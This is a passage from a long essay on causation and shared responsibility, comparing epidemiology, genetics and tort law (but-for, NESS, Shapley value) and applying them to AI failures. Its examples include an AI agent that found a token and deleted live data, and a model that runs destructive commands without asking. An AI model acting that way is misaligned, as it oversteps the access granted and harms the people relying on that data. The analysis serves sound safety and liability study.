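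Sufficient sets can describe a sum, but the list of sets can be very long. If there are 100 equal factors and any 60 are enough, there are more than 10^28 minimal sufficient sets. It is much easier to add up the factors and compare the total with a threshold. This is a good reason to use addition for schizophrenia, which has many small, interchangeable factors. The maintenance job has one sufficient set with three factors of interest, so addition doesn't simplify it.

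### Smoking, asbestos and the choice of scale

It is tempting to identify a conjunction by looking for interaction. If two factors do much more together than their separate effects would suggest, perhaps the harm needs both. A standard example concerns lung cancer and comes from Hilt and colleagues (1986), in *Previous asbestos exposure and smoking habits in the county of Telemark, Norway*. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, give the risks as follows:

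| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Smoking alone adds 0.83 percentage points to the risk, and asbestos alone adds 0.55. If these effects added up, the risk with both would be 1.50%, a third of the reported figure. Smoking alone also multiplies the risk by 7.9, and asbestos alone by 5.6. If these ratios multiplied, the risk with both would be 5.30%, which is more than the reported figure. The combined effect is therefore more than additive but less than multiplicative.

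VanderWeele and Knol (2014) discuss slightly rounded versions of these risks in *A Tutorial on Interaction* and note that if two exposures both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales.

Latent liability is another scale on which effects can be added. Wray and Goddard (2010), in *Multi-locus models of genetic risk of disease*, give the formula for converting a risk into a distance from the threshold. A risk of 0.12% corresponds to a distance of 3.04 standard deviations. Smoking reduces the distance to 2.35 and asbestos reduces it to 2.47, so they add 0.69 and 0.56 to latent liability. If their effects add, exposure to both would reduce the distance to 1.78, which corresponds to a risk of about 3.7%. Wray and Goddard also describe a model that adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, as logistic regression does, and it predicts a risk of 5.1%.

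| Method of combining the two effects | Predicted risk with both | Reported risk of 4.51% is |
|---|---|---|
| Add the increases in risk | 1.50% | higher |
| Add the shifts in latent liability | 3.7% | higher |
| Add the logarithms of the odds ratios | 5.1% | lower |
| Multiply the risk ratios | 5.30% | lower |

The reported risk is 3.0 points above the simple sum, and the threshold accounts for about 2.2 of them. An extra shift of only 0.09 in latent liability would account for the rest. So most of the apparent synergy could come from the threshold, without any special reaction between smoke and asbestos in the lungs. A researcher working with odds would even conclude that their combined effect was slightly smaller than expected. Visscher and Wray found that the choice between these two curves hardly matters for conclusions about genes, but it matters here because the baseline risk is very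 low and each exposure has a large effect.

The four risks are probably projections rather than counts of actual cases, since Hilt and colleagues surveyed 21,453 men and expected about 270 lung cancers among them over the next ten years. If the projections assumed a particular way of combining smoking and asbestos, the joint risk partly reflects that assumption. The threshold calculation is also sensitive to small changes in the risks. With a baseline of 0.11%, the rounded figure that VanderWeele and Knol use, it gives just under 4%. The point about scales doesn't depend on the risks being accurate.

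Some decisions have a right scale. VanderWeele and Knol recommend using differences in risk to decide whom to protect first. Removing asbestos would lower a smoker's risk by 3.56 percentage points and a non-smoker's by only 0.55, so removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Ratios would wrongly favor non-smokers, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 5.6 and smokers' risk by 4.7. Likewise, someone with a limited budget for AI safeguards should put them where they prevent the most failures, even if the proportional reduction is larger elsewhere.

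### Conjunctions inside a sum

Risk figures can sometimes show that some people would get the disease with both exposures but not with either alone. By VanderWeele and Knol's test, this is true if the risk with both exposures is greater than the two single-exposure risks added together. The test works even if an exposure protects some people. The reported 4.51% is well above the sum of 0.95% and 0.67%. The test assumes that nothing else, such as smokers having worked in more dangerous jobs, explains the differences between the groups.

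This result is compatible with a simple sum. Smoking adds 0.69 to latent liability and asbestos adds 0.56, so a person who would be 1.0 below the threshold without either exposure gets cancer only with both. For someone 0.5 below the threshold, either exposure would be enough. In the threshold calculation, 3.7% of people with both exposures get cancer, and 2.8% of people with both exposures get cancer but would not have with only one. Effects that add up across the population can therefore both be necessary in an individual case.

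Investigators of AI failures can easily miss this difference, because three conditions can each be necessary in one incident even if the system as a whole works as a sum. The difference appears when other conditions change. For the person 1.0 below the threshold, another exposure worth 0.7 could replace smoking, but in the maintenance job nothing could replace write access, however careless the model was.

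In *Understanding interactions between risk factors*, Diaz-Gallo, Brynedal and colleagues (2021) chose disease mechanisms and simulated the pattern of risk each one produced. In their simulated populations of a million people, each of two risk factors made a hidden component of the disease more likely. When either component was enough for the disease, and the disease was rare, the increases in risk added up. When the disease needed both components, the risk ratios multiplied. They also simulated diseases that needed a minimum number out of five components, and the joint effect fell between the sum and the product. When the minimum was three, it was about 71% of the way from the sum to the product.

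The reported combined risk from smoking and asbestos is about 79% of the way from the sum to the product, which is roughly what a threshold of this kind would produce. But this is weak evidence of a threshold, because other mechanisms can also produce intermediate values. Diaz-Gallo and colleagues also found that in a study comparing patients with healthy people, a mismatch in the two groups' ancestry could look exactly like a disease that needed both components. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative pattern points to a particular biological mechanism.

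### Which structure AI failures have

An AI system's design is usually a better guide than statistics on past failures to whether factors add up or must all be present. Someone programmed the bank's system to add points and compare the total with 100, so its factors add up. Losing the deleted records required several factors together, because either permissions or backups could have prevented the loss. An agent with read-only access can't delete the data no matter how many other things go wrong. The PocketOS deletion came close to this, except that the agent found a token that allowed it to delete the data.

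Many safeguards work only some of the time, which produces a mixed case. Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from giving instructions for making poison. In separate tests on the same harmful requests, the model fails to refuse 10%, an automatic filter misses 30%, and a human reviewer misses 50%. If the failures are independent, 1.5% of requests get past all three.

In any single incident, all three safeguards failed and each failure was necessary, so the causes form a conjunction. But the company can offset a weaker safeguard with a stronger one. If the filter fails twice as often, halving the model's failure rate keeps the overall rate at 1.5%. Wray and Goddard point out that multiplying risks is the same as adding their logarithms, so the safeguards add up on a logarithmic scale. An engineer setting the overall failure rate can use this additive mathematics, even though someone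 investigating one incident finds three necessary failures.

The calculation depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of safety is a slice with holes that move over time, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In the chatbot example, a request in a rare language might get past the model, the filter and the reviewer together. At worst, every request that got past the model would also get past the other two, and the overall rate would be 10% instead of 1.5%, even though each safeguard performed as well as before in its own test. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend studying the whole system's properties instead of looking for one root cause, which makes sense here because no test of a single safeguard would reveal the problem.

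A factor that must be present can itself depend on factors that add up. The deleted-records example assumes the model never asks before deleting, but a real model may ask only sometimes, depending on its training, the wording of the request and what it has just read. Many small influences could make it more or less likely to issue the command. A threshold model might describe that part of the failure reasonably well, but it would not describe how the command then combines with write access and badly placed backups.

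Diaz-Gallo and colleagues simulated a nested case, in which a disease required one component plus either of two others. The risks matched this structure, multiplying between components that were both required and adding between the two alternatives. But an investigator often has only one incident, while they had a million simulated people and knew the mechanism in advance.

### What carries over to a strict conjunction

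A sum can represent a strict conjunction. For example, each of the three conditions behind the deleted records could get one point, with the threshold set at three. But the points are arbitrary. If the developer's condition gets five points, the other two get three each, and the threshold is 11, the loss still occurs only when all three are present. The developer's share of the points is a third under the first scheme and 45% under the second. Both schemes correctly predict whether the loss occurs for all eight combinations of conditions, so no record of losses, however long, could be evidence for one over the other.

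In the genetic model, the size of a shift is meaningful because a factor changes the risk by different amounts against many different backgrounds, and researchers can check whether one shift fits them all. In the strict conjunction, each condition has only four possible backgrounds, and it determines the outcome in only one of them.

Heritability doesn't help either, because it depends on the population, as with tuberculosis. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both particular genes and a diet of yellow corn. It looks genetic to a farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, and dietary to one who keeps only the susceptible strain but feeds some of the birds white corn. Similarly, if several companies gave the same careless model the same access, differences in their losses would depend entirely on their backups. If they all had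 the same badly placed backups and gave their agents write access, the differences would depend entirely on the model.

Sufficient sets work much better than the liability-threshold model when every factor must be present. They apply to a single event and don't require a bell curve or a choice of scale. Investigators of software failures may have an advantage over epidemiologists in using them. Rothman and Greenland say that most and sometimes all of the components of a sufficient set are unknown for biological effects, whereas logs and permission settings can reveal many of the components that led to a deletion. An investigator can then ask which other sufficient sets are still in place and which single change would break the most of them. But sufficient sets don't show how much each component contributed, and they don't come from the liability-threshold model used for schizophrenia.

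## What counts as a legal cause when several conditions are needed

Before a court decides how much anyone pays, it asks whether each defendant's conduct was a cause at all. The answer is yes or no, so the court doesn't need to divide responsibility into shares to reach it. American lawyers have used several tests for causation, which give the same result for the deleted records, where each condition was necessary, but different results when a harm had more causes than were needed to produce it.

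### The but-for test

The usual starting point in the United States is section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the common law that courts often follow but don't have to. Section 26 adopts the but-for test, and its comments add that the conduct need only be one of the causes. The others may be innocent or wrongful, known or unknown. So the deployer of the agent that deleted the records can't disprove causation just by showing that the hosting firm kept the backups in the wrong place.

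The but-for test can still apply when a harm has several possible causes. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another* (2021), a nurse practitioner had attributed a patient's shortness of breath to asthma and allergies, and missed a blockage in the arteries of her lungs. The patient later died. The jury found that the nurse was negligent but that her negligence did not cause the death. A defense expert had testified that the disease was already so advanced that a correct diagnosis would have changed nothing. The family wanted a looser test because the case involved several possible causes and more than one defendant. The court refused because a jury can apply the but-for test to each defendant separately.

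The test applies to the careless part of what a defendant did. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) defines that part by the smallest change that would have made the conduct careful. To test the deployer's conduct, we therefore imagine the same agent doing the same job with read-only access, not a world in which the company never used AI.

The but-for test can produce odd results. Suppose a deployer carelessly gives an agent a token that can delete live data, and the agent uses it to delete everything. Suppose also that another firm had carelessly left a second such token in an unrelated file, and that the agent would have found and used it if the first had not worked. The deployer's carelessness is then not a but-for cause of the loss, even though the agent used the deployer's token, because the data would have been lost anyway.

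The classic case in which the but-for test fails is *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire would have been enough, neither was necessary, so the test implies that neither was a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody and nothing would then have caused the loss. The test has the same problem in the example of the frozen bank account.

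### Substantial factor

For much of the twentieth century, American courts decided such cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) traces the phrase to an article by the legal scholar Jeremiah Smith, who was writing about how far responsibility should extend and had no objection to the but-for test. The first two Restatements used the phrase more widely. They required every negligent defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor, which normally meant it also had to be a but-for cause. They made an exception for two active forces that were each sufficient alone to cause the harm.

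The exception handles the two fires, but it fails in an example from Wright. A chain can hold 200 pounds. Bob carelessly lets a link rust, which reduces the limit to 150. Carol carelessly hangs 220 pounds on the chain, and it breaks at the rusty link. It would have broken without the rust, because 220 is more than 200, and it would have broken without Carol's extra 20 pounds, because 200 is more than 150, so neither the rust nor the extra weight is a but-for cause. The exception doesn't help because rust is a passive condition, not an active force. This would be a serious gap for AI failures, where the careless condition is often passive, like a missing confirmation step.

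The phrase also gives a jury little guidance. Weigand quotes the torts scholar Dan Dobbs, who called the test "not so much a test as an incantation". In a 1988 asbestos case that Weigand discusses, the judge distinguished a substantial factor from one so slight that it could not reasonably be said to have contributed. Jurors can use that distinction to dismiss small contributions, but not to decide whether something contributed at all.

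The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed that the substantial-factor test was confusing and dropped it, even for cases like the two fires. The test survives in Massachusetts only for harm from toxic substances, according to *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor* (Creedon and Gazda, 2021). The state's model jury instructions now include a separate instruction for "the rare case" of several simultaneous causes that were each sufficient to produce the harm (*Premises Liability*, 2024).

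### The polluters

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test is more general. A condition counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an early version in 1959, and Wright (1985) developed and named the test in *Causation in Tort Law*. It is close to Mackie's INUS condition, but applies to a single event.

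In the case of the two fires, one set of conditions contains the railway's fire, dry fuel and the absence of rain, but not the other fire. That set was enough to burn the property, but would not have been enough without the railway's fire. The same reasoning applies to the other fire, so both are causes.

The words "actually present" matter when one cause takes effect before another. If the railway's fire had arrived after the other fire had already burned down a house, it would not have been a cause, because one condition in its set, a house to burn, would have been missing. The test also gives a sensible answer about the two tokens. The deployer's carelessness was a cause because the set containing its token was complete. The agent never used the other firm's token, so that set was incomplete and that firm's carelessness was not a cause.

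Wikisum's *Wright* gives a version of a pollution example in which seven firms each release one unit, and five units are enough to do the damage. Each firm can truthfully say that its unit was harmless alone and that the other six would have done the same damage without it. But every firm is a cause, because its unit and any four others are enough to do the damage, while those four alone are not. Each firm belongs to 15 of the 21 possible groups of five.

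The legal scholar Jane Stapleton's version, which Wright describes, is easier to apply. One mentally removes other factors one at a time until the factor in question makes a difference. With two of the other firms gone, five remain, and removing the firm in question as well prevents the damage.

This is a threshold case, like the liability-threshold model. The two tests disagree once the total exceeds the threshold:

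| Firms releasing one unit | Damage | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | None | None |
| 5 | Yes | All 5 | All 5 |
| 6 | Yes | None | All 6 |
| 7 | Yes | None | All 7 |

With exactly five firms, every unit is necessary, so the case has the same structure as the deleted records. If a sixth firm also polluted, none of the six would be a cause under the but-for test, but all six would be causes under the NESS test. A court that uses NESS can therefore identify the causes without working out whether the factors add up or must all be present. An investigator trying to prevent the damage still has to work this out, because prevention requires stopping one firm if there are five but three if there are seven.

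Courts treated many small contributions that cross a threshold together as causes of the harm long before anyone named the test, and they did so without a model from genetics. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mill owners in New York had discharged sewage into a creek, and the stench made the plaintiff's land useless. The court described each discharge as "merely nominal" but held that all of the defendants had caused the injury.

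### How small a contribution can be

The NESS test may count too many things as causes. Wright considers two polluters who release 15 units and 11 units, when 15 are enough to cause the harm. The smaller release was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, but Wright still counts it as a cause, because its 11 units and four of the other polluter's make 15. He insists that this is not a verbal trick, since the larger polluter did release at least four units. But the same reasoning would also apply to a firm that released a thousandth of a unit. In schizophrenia, it would count practically every risk variant a patient carries as a cause, however small its effect.

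The NESS test can also count people as causes when they made no difference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a killer uses a gun that someone sold him, although he could easily have got another. The seller is still a cause under the test. Similarly, if a criminal uses attack code from an AI model, and the same code was available on a public website, the model's output is still a cause of the attack. Even if the model made the attack no more likely, as its developer would probably argue, that isn't a reason to deny causation under NESS.

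Section 27 of the current Restatement adopts much of this approach. Its main rule, quoted in Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, covers acts that would each have been a factual cause without the others. This covers the two fires but not the polluters. A comment extends the rule to "causal sets", so that an act insufficient alone can count if it was a necessary part of a group of acts that was sufficient. Section 36 excuses a negligent party that made only a trivial contribution to such a set. The firm with a thousandth of a unit would therefore be a factual cause but would not have to pay. A firm with one unit out of seven would not be excused on this ground, because its contribution is more than trivial.

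The excuse in section 36 applies only to causes that qualify under section 27. It does not cover a small act of carelessness that was necessary for the harm, so the hosting firm could not use it to argue that its part in the deletion was minor.

Weigand objects that causal sets make people liable for harm when their conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. He is a defense lawyer and represented the defendants in the Massachusetts case, but the objection has other support. The Massachusetts court quotes the US Supreme Court, which said in 2014 that such conduct cannot "in a strict sense" be said to have caused the outcome, but accepted in the same decision that less demanding standards are sometimes necessary. I see no attractive alternative in the polluters' case, because if none of the seven is a cause, the victim gets nothing simply because too many firms broke the rules.

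Liability is harder to decide when the other sufficient cause was innocent. Suppose an agent deletes a database at the same moment that an unavoidable hardware fault destroys it. Kohn reports that the American Law Institute considered barring recovery of damages in such cases. Supporters thought it unfair to hold a defendant liable for harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing. Kohn replies that a careless party could then escape liability merely because an innocent cause coincided with its carelessness.

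### Proof from population rates

The tests so far assume that we know what happened. Often we only know how frequently a harm occurs with and without some exposure. Lawyers then distinguish general causation, whether the exposure can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this claimant's harm. Sanders (2009) notes that every claim requires both, although the same evidence often proves them together. For example, a log that shows an agent deleting a database proves both that an agent can cause this kind of harm and that this one did.

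Suppose a hospital introduces an AI tool for deciding which patients need further tests, and the share of patients with a missed cancer diagnosis rises from 2% to 3%. If nothing else changed, the tool can cause missed diagnoses. But two of every three patients with a missed diagnosis would have had one anyway, and we can't tell from the rates which patients those are.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft that deals with disease at length, describes how courts apply the more-than-50% standard of proof to population studies. If the relative risk, RR, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, the share of exposed cases in excess of the usual number is

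(RR − 1) / RR

The probability of causation exceeds one half when the relative risk is greater than 2, so courts generally let a jury find specific causation if the exposure more than doubled the risk. For asbestos and lung cancer in non-smokers, the earlier relative risk of 5.6 gives a probability of 82%. The hospital's tool has a relative risk of 1.5, which gives 33%, so the patient would lose.

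According to the draft, this reasoning is sound only if the study found a real causal effect, measured it reliably, and covered people similar to the claimant. Evidence about the claimant can also change the figure. Suppose lost test results caused half of the diagnoses that doctors would have missed anyway, and the hospital can show that this patient's results were not lost. Among such patients, the tool accounts for one in two missed diagnoses, so the probability rises from 33% to 50%, which is still not quite enough.

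The liability-threshold model shows why similarity to the people in the study matters so much. Take the earlier example of an exposure that adds 0.5 to everyone's latent liability to schizophrenia:

| Person | Risk without and with the exposure | Relative risk | Excess share of exposed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the general population | 1.0% and 3.4% | 3.4 | 71% |
| Sibling of a patient | 10.4% and 22.4% | 2.2 | 54% |
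| Identical twin of a patient | 42% and 62% | 1.5 | 32% |

The same exposure meets the doubling rule for the first two people but not for the twin, even though it raises the twin's risk by the most percentage points. A court that applied the general population's relative risk to a twin would greatly overstate the probability that the exposure was necessary, so the genetic model has a modest legal use.

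The doubling rule also works poorly when there are many small causes. A typical common variant linked to schizophrenia has a relative risk of about 1.01, far below the rule's threshold of 2. If hundreds of such variants together made someone ill, none of them would count as a cause under the rule, much as none of the seven polluters counts as one under the but-for test.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have a more basic objection. They argue that the excess share is not the probability of causation, because an exposure can contribute to cases that would have occurred anyway. If 10 out of 1,000 unexposed workers develop a disease by the age of 70, compared with 15 out of 1,000 exposed workers, the excess share is 5 out of 15, or 33%. But the totals at age 70 would be the same if the exposure had also brought on the other 10 cases a decade early. In that case it harmed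 all 15 workers, and the true probability is 100%.

If the exposure never prevents the disease, the formula therefore gives a minimum. A relative risk above 2 is still good evidence for the claimant, but one below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably played no part. The objection is strongest when a court requires the risk to have doubled. For the missed diagnoses, it is weaker if the only question is whether doctors found the cancer at a particular appointment, and stronger if the tool also delayed diagnoses that would have been late anyway.

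### Fairchild and Sienkiewicz

The UK courts have made an exception for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos dust while working for several employers who were all at fault, and nobody could show whose dust had triggered the disease. The House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages from any employer that had materially increased the risk.

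In *Sienkiewicz* (2011), the UK Supreme Court found for the claimant, applying the exception even though only one employer was at fault. The victim had been exposed to small amounts of asbestos dust while working in a factory's office, and she had also breathed the low levels present in the general air. The factory had raised her risk by 18%, a relative risk of 1.18. It therefore accounted for only about 15% of her total risk, and she would have fallen far short of a doubling test. Courts created the exception because medical science could not trace the disease to a particular exposure, and someone harmed by an AI system could not count on a court extending it to software.

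Oliphant (2016), in *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty*, faults the ordinary rule because a business that repeatedly adds a risk smaller than the existing one never pays, however many people it harms. The rule also makes a business that more than doubles the risk pay for people it did not harm. The maker of the hospital's tool would pay nothing at a relative risk of 1.5. At 2.5 it would pay every patient with a missed diagnosis, even though doctors would have missed 40% of those cancers anyway.

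Another solution is to shift the burden of proof. In Oliphant's standard example, two hunters carelessly fire toward a bystander, only one bullet hits, and nobody can tell whose it was. Under section 28 of the Restatement, a claimant who sues everyone involved and proves that each wrongfully exposed them to the risk can require the defendants to prove which of them did not cause the harm. This could help a customer whose database was deleted by one of two carelessly designed agents, if nobody can tell from the logs which one did it. Oliphant notes that this kind of uncertainty is a matter of "either … or". The rule isn't needed for the deleted records, because the three companies' conditions were all causes together.

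### Proximate cause

Every test so far leaves a long list of causes. The law then excludes those that involve no negligence, and the proximate cause requirement excludes negligent conduct that has the wrong kind of connection to the harm.

Suppose a driver speeds for ten minutes, and a tree then falls on the car. At a legal speed the car would have been somewhere else, so the speeding was a but-for cause. But speeding doesn't make trees more likely to fall on cars. Hart and Honoré at first refused to call the speeding a cause. Wright reports that after criticism from Mackie, they accepted that it was a cause and that the driver escapes responsibility because the injury had too little to do with the risk the driver had carelessly created.

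To decide proximate cause, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court asks whether the harm was within the foreseeable risk that made the conduct negligent, and describes this as partly a matter of policy and pragmatic judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this question from causation less readily, and argues that some distinctions between kinds of causal contribution may be real. In a study Wright cites, almost a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood the term "proximate cause", some taking it to mean an approximate or estimated cause. The current Restatement calls the subject "scope of liability" instead.

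The deployer can hardly dispute that it was a legal cause of the deleted records, because losing live data is exactly the risk of giving an agent unnecessary write access. The hosting firm has a similarly weak argument, since backups are meant to protect against deletion. The developer has a better argument if it sold the model for drafting emails and could not have expected anyone to let it run a database. Its careless training would still be a but-for cause, but the loss might be outside the foreseeable risk.

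A condition can also be necessary for a loss only by coincidence. Suppose the software company carelessly ran the maintenance job a day late, and the hosting firm had moved the backups within reach only that morning. The loss wouldn't have happened without the delay, but running a job late doesn't generally make a deletion more likely. The delay would therefore be a true cause but not a proximate one. The other conditions could all still be proximate causes, because a loss can have more than one.

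### New rules on proof for AI

A developer or deployer might try to blame the AI system at this stage. Courts sometimes hold that a later, independent act breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, and an agent that chooses its own commands can look like an independent actor. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

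So a defendant in a California court could not use the OECD monitor's description of the PocketOS deletion as the agent's "autonomous decision" as a defense. But the law is narrow, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The claimant must still prove the case, and the developer in our example could argue that the use was unforeseeable or that the deployer was more careless.

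The European Union has gone further in helping claimants with proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume some of these in certain circumstances:

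- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the link or both if proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that what they are trying to prove is likely.

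The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the agent's command had also destroyed a private customer's family photographs. If the customer established that running destructive commands without asking was a defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the loss. The developer could rebut this by showing that an administrator had typed the command by hand, but not by showing that the backups were also in the wrong place. A defect need only be one of the causes, and under the directive a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

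The case of the patient with the missed diagnosis depends largely on how courts read "likely", which the directive's articles don't define. If they read it as more than 50%, a relative risk of 1.5 will again be too low without other evidence. A 2017 vaccine case offers some precedent for flexibility. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's highest court allowed national courts to infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

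The directive does not cover the wholesaler whose order records the agent deleted, because it provides compensation only to natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered businesses too and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The wholesaler therefore has to prove causation under national law or rely on its contracts.

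## Whether causes that interact have separate shares

Once a court has identified the causes of a loss, it may also want to know how much each one contributed. The case for using schizophrenia as a template assumes that the genetic model gives the size of each contribution. The model's best-known figure is heritability, so the first question is what an estimate of 80% implies about one patient.

### Heritability and a single patient

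The geneticist Lewontin (2006) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that nobody can put numbers on the causes of a single event when those causes interact. So even if schizophrenia is 80% heritable, we cannot conclude that genes caused 80% of a particular patient's illness. When two builders each lay part of a wall, we can fairly compare their work by counting their bricks. But if one builder only makes the mortar that the other uses, comparing the amount of mortar with the number of bricks tells us nothing about who did more.

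Geneticists avoid the problem by studying differences within a population instead. An analysis of variance divides these differences into parts associated with genes, with environments and with particular combinations of the two. As with yellow shanks, the result depends on which genes and environments are common.

The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose model A fails on 2% of short jobs and 10% of long ones, while model B fails on 6% of both. At a company with equal numbers of short and long jobs, the two models have the same average failure rate, so an analysis of variance would find no overall effect of the model. If 90% of the jobs are short, model A averages 2.8% against 6% for model B, and the choice of model looks important, though neither model has changed. An investigator would learn more from a table of failure rates for each model on each kind of job, the equivalent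 of what Lewontin calls a norm of reaction.

A heritability estimate can even obscure the role of a human decision. In one of Lewontin's examples, genes affect skin color, employers discriminate by skin color, and the people they reject earn less. An analysis of variance would then show that economic success is heritable, although the employers are the ones who need to change.

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, the philosopher Northcott (2006) reports wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case. Northcott argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength even for populations.

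### Adding liability and crossing a threshold

Lewontin made an exception for causes whose effects add up, because the effect of one then doesn't depend on the level of the others. The philosopher Sober's 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010) gives an example from physics, in which gravity and electricity both accelerate a particle. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force. If gravity pulls with three units of force and electricity with one in the same direction, gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration. A physicist can work this out from the particle without comparing it with others.

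The liability-threshold model adds the effects of genes and circumstances, much as Newton added forces. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of one person's latent liability came from genes, even though nobody can measure it. With a heritability of 0.8, patients' liability is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the population mean, of which 2.13 comes from genes and 0.53 from everything else. So genes account for 80% of the average patient's excess liability.

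The share can differ from patient to patient, however. One patient could reach 2.4 with 1.4 from genes and 1.0 from everything else, which makes the excess 58% genetic. Another could reach the same total with 2.6 from genes and −0.2 from slightly protective circumstances, which makes the genetic share more than 100%.

It is also not a share of the illness, which consists in crossing the threshold of 2.33. The first patient would have had a latent liability of 1.0 with average genes and 1.4 with average circumstances. Both are below the threshold, so both parts were necessary, just as all three conditions were necessary to delete the records. The second patient would have become ill even in average circumstances.

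In the model as a whole, nearly every patient would have stayed well with average genes, and about two thirds would have stayed well with average circumstances. Those figures add up to about 167%. Even a court that knew every patient's exact latent liability would need a rule for dividing the cases in which both genes and circumstances were necessary.

### Degree of responsibility

One such rule comes from computer science. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was necessary, but each voter still seems partly responsible for the victory, though less so than if the result had been 6–5. Their degree of responsibility is

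1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. After a 6–5 win, k is zero for each of the winner's voters, so each has a degree of 1. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch first, so each has a degree of 1/6. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of zero.

The loss of the deleted records depended on each condition, so the developer, the deployer and the hosting firm all have a degree of 1. In the case of the seven polluters, any five are enough to do the damage. Two others would have to stop before a given firm made a difference, so each firm's degree is 1/3.

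These degrees are not shares, because they add up to 3 for the deleted records and to 2⅓ for the polluters. A court that multiplied each degree by the loss would award far too much.

An investigator may find degrees of responsibility more useful. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If the software company kept three separate copies of the records, each copy would have a degree of 1/3 for the records' survival, because the company could lose any two. If it kept only one, that copy would have a degree of 1, which would mean that the records could not survive its loss.

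The degree of responsibility can depend on how the investigator describes the case. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's degree is 1 if the investigator may consider a situation in which she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses, and 1/2 if that situation is too unreasonable to consider. Similarly, if the deployer's agent used one careless token while another firm's token lay unused in a file, the deployer's degree would be 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator may imagine the agent failing to use the second token. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) therefore considers a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical.

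A second measure, the degree of blame, takes into account what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

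In the earlier example, 6% of deployers both gave agents write access and kept their backups within reach. Suppose a developer knew only this figure when it released a model that never asks before deleting. Its degree of blame for a loss at any one deployer would be 0.06. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer might argue about what someone should have known rather than what they did know, which is close to foreseeability in negligence. They also say that their measures leave out intentions and available alternatives, so a high degree of blame does not show that anyone acted wrongly.

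### The Shapley value

Economists have a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint activity into shares that always add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies it to legal cases by treating the wrongdoers as players who jointly produce a loss.

The first step is to work out the loss that each possible group of wrongdoers would have caused if the others had behaved properly. Every loss except the full group's is hypothetical. The second step is to add the wrongdoers one at a time and assign each the increase in loss that results. Since these increases depend on the order, the last step is to average each wrongdoer's increase over every possible order.

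The three conditions behind the deleted records can be added in six orders. In each order, the loss is zero until the last condition is added, and then it is $900,000. Each company's condition comes last in two of the six orders, so each company has a Shapley value of $300,000, or one third of the loss. For the seven polluters, the damage always occurs when the fifth firm joins. Each firm is fifth in one seventh of the orders, so each has a share of 1/7.

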